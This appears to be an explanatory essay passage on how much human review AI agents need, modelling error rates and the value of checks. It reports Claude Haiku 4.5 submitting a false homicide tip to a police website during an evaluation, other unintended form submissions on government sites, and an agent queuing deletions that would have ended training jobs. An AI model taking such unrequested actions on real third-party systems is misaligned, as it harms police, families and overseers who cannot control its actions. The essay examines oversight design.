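On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

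Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

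The false tip is a clear example of third-party loss. Anthropic decided how closely to supervise the model, but the police had to deal with the result, and a more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or hurt a family. Having a person approve each form before the model submitted it to a police department would have cost Anthropic very little, but a company that counts only the damage to its own systems would see no reason to do it.

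The two-month delay also shows the limits of checking afterwards. Logs of an agent's actions are useful only if someone reads them, and a company gets no error message when its agent submits an unwanted form on another organisation's website. The police were better placed to notice the tip but could not easily have known that an AI had written it.

### Whether better models need less review

Better models give companies a good reason to review less, because each check costs the same but finds fewer errors. The opposing argument is that companies also use better models for more work and more important work, and that the remaining errors are harder to find. Both arguments can be right, because the value of each check can fall while the total number of errors rises.

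Suppose a company makes 1,000 code changes a month, and 10% contain a significant error. People review 80% of the changes and catch half of the errors in those they review. Later, the company makes 10,000 changes a month, and 5% contain a significant error. The table applies the error exposure formula from the first section.

| Situation | Changes | Error rate | Review rate | Errors reaching users |
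|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 60 |
| Ten times as many reviews | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 300 |
| Same number of reviews | 10,000 | 5% | 8% | 480 |
| Same number of reviews, after an AI reviewer removes 70% of errors | 10,000 | 1.5% | 8% | 144 |

If the company does not hire more reviewers, errors reaching users rise from 60 to 480 a month, even though the model is twice as reliable. Even if people reviewed all 10,000 changes, they would have to catch 88% of the errors to bring the number back to 60. An AI reviewer stops far more errors than the remaining human reviews, which in the last row stop only six of the 150 errors that reach them.

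More errors in total do not necessarily leave people worse off. In the third row, the chance that any one change contains an uncaught error falls from 6% to 4.8%, and users get ten times as many improvements. The total matters more when a single error can do widespread damage, such as exposing every customer's data. Ten times as many changes then create more chances for such damage, which the extra features don't make up for.

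#### What one check is worth

When the error rate halves, the loss from an error must double for a check to keep its value. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. If losses rose by the same 25% while the error rate halved, a check would be worth 37.5% less than before. If reviewers also found only 40% of the errors instead of 50%, a check would lose half its value.

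However, a task's value is a poor measure of the damage it can do. Tidying up old files may be worth $10 to the user but destroy a month of work if it goes wrong. At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped an agent from carrying out deletions it had queued, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An average over all tasks gives little weight to cases like this, where a check is most valuable.

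Checks may also become more expensive. The typical pull request at He and colleagues' company nearly doubled in length, and finding a subtle mistake takes more skill than finding an obvious one. The researchers cite evidence that the ability to evaluate AI-written code is still concentrated among experienced developers, and that long-term reliance on AI can erode it. Companies that let software write and review nearly everything may therefore have fewer people able to do the difficult checks.

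He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track which code nobody has read. For example, a company could let software approve corrections to a help page but require two experienced developers to review anything that touches payments or deletes data.

Asking people less often might also make them more attentive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 requests. But even early on they missed about five out of six, so a company that saves human review for its riskiest actions should still test its reviewers with planted errors.
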